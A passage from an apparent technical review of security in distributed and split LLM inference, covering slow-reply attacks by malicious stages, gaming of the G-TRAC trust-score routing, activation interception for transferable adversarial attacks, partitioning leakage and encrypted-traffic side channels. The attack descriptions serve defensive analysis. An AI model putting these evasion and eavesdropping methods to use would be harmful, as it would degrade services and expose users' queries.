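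These recovery methods start when a machine stops responding, so a machine that responds slowly on purpose may never trigger them. Suppose a client allows each stage two seconds before replacing it. In the earlier example, each of eight stages takes 40 ms per token. If one malicious stage takes 1.9 seconds instead, no call fails, but each token takes 2.18 seconds and a 200-token answer takes over seven minutes instead of 64 seconds.

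Nair and Saini (2026), in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, state that they consider only crashes, not Byzantine behaviour. In their design, every machine runs a complete model and may forward a query to a peer that has already processed the same opening text. Each machine broadcasts a list of the texts in its cache at regular intervals, and the others suspect a crash when the broadcasts stop. A malicious peer could advertise popular texts, keep broadcasting and hold every query it receives until the sender gives up. The sender would lose only time, because it could still answer with its own copy of the model, whereas a client in split inference has no complete model to fall back on.

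Deliberate delay is hard to prove because honest delays vary so much. When Borzunov and colleagues ran the 176-billion-weight BLOOM model on ten servers, a single client got 1.65 tokens a second, while ten clients got 1.17 each. With ten clients and slower connections, raising the network's round-trip time from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced the speed from 1.05 to 0.34. A threefold slowdown can therefore happen without an attack. Even a small added delay can slow the service considerably. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* projects 15 to 19 tokens a second with a round trip of 20 ms, about twice the speed measured at 80 ms, so an extra 60 ms would roughly halve the speed.

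Replaying a stage's computation does not help either, because the late activation is correct and the verifier clears the machine. If stage 5 signs a statement that it sent its activation at once, and stage 6 signs one that the activation arrived a second late, either statement may be false, or both may be true and the connection between them congested. The verifier cannot tell which, because it cannot recreate the state of the network at that moment.

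### What timeouts, reputation and spare machines can do

A timeout limits how long a stage can hold up each token. A shorter timeout limits the delay further but also removes honest machines. If one honest reply in 1,000 arrives after the timeout, 80 per cent of 200-token answers from eight stages will include at least one unnecessary replacement, and each replacement requires a replay. During general congestion, the replacements would be slow too, and the replays would add to the traffic.

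Reputation lets a client avoid machines that have failed before. In G-TRAC, the system presented in *Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge*, a central server keeps a trust score $r$ between 0 and 1 for every machine, and an estimate $\hat{\ell}$ of its delay. Clients exclude machines whose score is below 0.96 and then look for the chain with the lowest total cost, where each machine costs

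$$C = \hat{\ell} + (1 - r)\,T$$

and $T$ is the timeout, 25 seconds in the tests. A machine that replies in 10 ms but has a score of 0.7 costs 7.51 seconds. One that takes 300 ms and has a score of 0.999 costs only 0.325. If a stage fails, the client replaces it once and tries again.

The tests ran a version of GPT-2 on 336 simulated machines, hosted on 12 real devices, including two phones. Some of the simulated machines were "honey pots", which added almost no delay but failed in 20 to 35 per cent of requests. Routing by speed alone completed at most 20 per cent of answers, because it kept sending requests to honey pots. G-TRAC completed all the answers of 10 and 20 tokens and nearly all those of 50. Routing by reliability alone completed every answer but took 4.4 seconds per token on the longest ones, compared with 2.4 for G-TRAC.

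The honey pots failed at random, however, with a fixed probability. An attacker who knew the rules could do better by replying just before the timeout. This does not count as a failure, so the machine's score rises by 0.03 if the request succeeds. Its delay estimate also rises, because each new estimate is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the latest measurement. A single reply after two seconds raises an estimate of 40 ms to 628 ms, and clients will then prefer other machines. The delay estimate therefore works against a machine that is always slow, but it does not stop one that behaves well for weeks and then delays a single urgent query.

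The measured delay also includes time spent on the network, so an honest machine with a congested connection looks the same as a malicious one. A real failure lowers the score by 0.2, enough to take even a machine with a perfect score below the limit. Clients report the failures, so a dishonest client could probably drive out honest machines with false reports.

Spare machines protect the current answer as well as later ones. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three home computers were each available 90 per cent of the time and failed independently, at least one would be available 99.9 per cent of the time. They warn that real failures are correlated, and recommend placing copies on separate power supplies and networks. By the same calculation, a chain of eight stages with one such machine per stage would be complete only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99.2 per cent with three machines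 per stage. An attacker who owns all three machines for a stage can still stop that stage.

A spare machine that stays idle until a failure has to rebuild the cache before it can take over. If two machines run the stage all the time, the client can continue with whichever result arrives first, at twice the computation. But a malicious machine can then get a false activation accepted by returning it first. With three machines, the client can wait for two matching results, which protects it against either one slow machine or one false result per stage.

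### Interception between device and cloud

So far the attacker has been one of the machines in the chain, but an outsider who can read an unencrypted connection sees the same activations as the receiving stage. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) recommends treating everything a split model sends as no less sensitive than the text itself.

Intercepted activations can also help an attacker fool the model. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers whose first layers run on a device and the rest in the cloud. The attacker does not know the model's weights or design, but can submit images and intercept the activations they produce. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate both those activations and the final answers.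 Images altered to fool the substitute often fool the real system too.

The researchers trained the substitute on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested the attack on another 5,000. With changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 per colour value, 96 per cent of the altered pictures fooled the real system, compared with 61 per cent when the substitute was trained without intercepted activations. A second type of attack also sends up to 100 trial pictures to the real system. Against the ResNet56 network, it succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time with intercepted activations and 69.6 per cent without. Even when the substitute had not been trained on the real system's answers, the activations raised the success rate from 67.4 to 95.7 per cent.

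The gain was smaller on photographs of house numbers. Success generally rose from 62–74 per cent to 73–94 per cent, depending on the model and where it was split, but in one case it fell by a percentage point. Interception could also make the attack less successful when the substitute was split at a very different depth from the real model.

All the pictures were small, and the attacker's training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, which helps the attacker. The attacker also has to get around any encryption, for instance by extracting the key from the device. Rossolini and colleagues describe a second route in which the attacker is a paying user of the split service and legitimately receives the activations, so encryption would not help. The attack matters mainly for secret models, because in a public swarm with an open model anyone can download the real weights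 instead of building a substitute.

### Three ways to divide an image model

How much an eavesdropper learns depends on how the devices divide the work. *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference* (Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. Vertical partitioning, which is unrelated to vertical federated learning, gives each device a group of layers, as in split inference. Horizontal partitioning divides every layer among the devices. Data partitioning cuts the image into tiles and gives each device one tile and a complete copy of the model.

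The attacker listens to one connection and, as an ordinary user, submits 40,000 pictures to train a decoder. The attack counts as successful if the model assigns the reconstructed picture to the same class as the original. Vertical partitioning was the most vulnerable and data partitioning the least. More devices made the attack harder under horizontal and data partitioning, because each connection then carried a smaller part of the information. Adding devices made no difference under vertical partitioning, where the full output of a layer still crossed the connection.

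The ranking partly reflects how the researchers defined success. Under data partitioning with four devices, the attacker intercepts an unaltered quarter of the original picture. The model may fail to classify a picture rebuilt from that quarter, but a person could still read a name or recognise a face in it. Data partitioning also doesn't work for a model too large to fit on one device.

### What encrypted connections protect

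Authenticated encryption stops outsiders from reading messages and lets the receiver detect any change to them. Mehrafrooz and colleagues argue that small devices often lack the resources to use it. On a slow ARM processor, the first of three devices took 4.432 seconds with Ascon, an encryption method designed for small devices, and 0.122 seconds without it.

That argument is much weaker for language models on ordinary computers. The activation after the second layer of MobileNet, one of the image models in the study, contains 401,408 numbers, or 1.6 MB at four bytes each. One token's activation in a model the size of GPT-3 is about 65 times smaller. The G-TRAC tests sent all traffic through an encrypted network, even to the phones, and the reported delays include the time this took.

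Encryption does not protect the query from the stages, which must decrypt each activation to use it. Authentication shows which machine sent a message but not whether its operator is honest. An outsider who controls a router can still delay or drop encrypted messages without reading them. This looks like a slow stage to the client, so a reputation system may penalise an honest machine.

Message sizes and timing also remain visible. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an observer can infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in which a chatbot streams its answer. It also lists earlier attacks that use the length of each token, the number of tokens in the answer, or the timing of techniques such as speculative decoding. These attacks target hosted chatbots, and their accuracy may be quite different for traffic between the stages of a distributed model.

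Some of the clues would disappear in a chain. Every token's activation is the same size, so message sizes between stages do not reveal the length of words. But the size of the prefill message reveals the length of the prompt, growing by 24 KiB per token in a model the size of GPT-3, and the number of later messages shows roughly how long the answer is. Speculative decoding could reveal more, because the client's guesses succeed more often for computer code than for creative writing.

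The client can hide the length of a prompt by padding it. If it rounds every prompt up to a multiple of 256 tokens, a 90-token prompt takes up 6 MiB instead of 2.1 MiB. Hiding the timing requires sending messages at fixed intervals long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so the user waits longer for every token.
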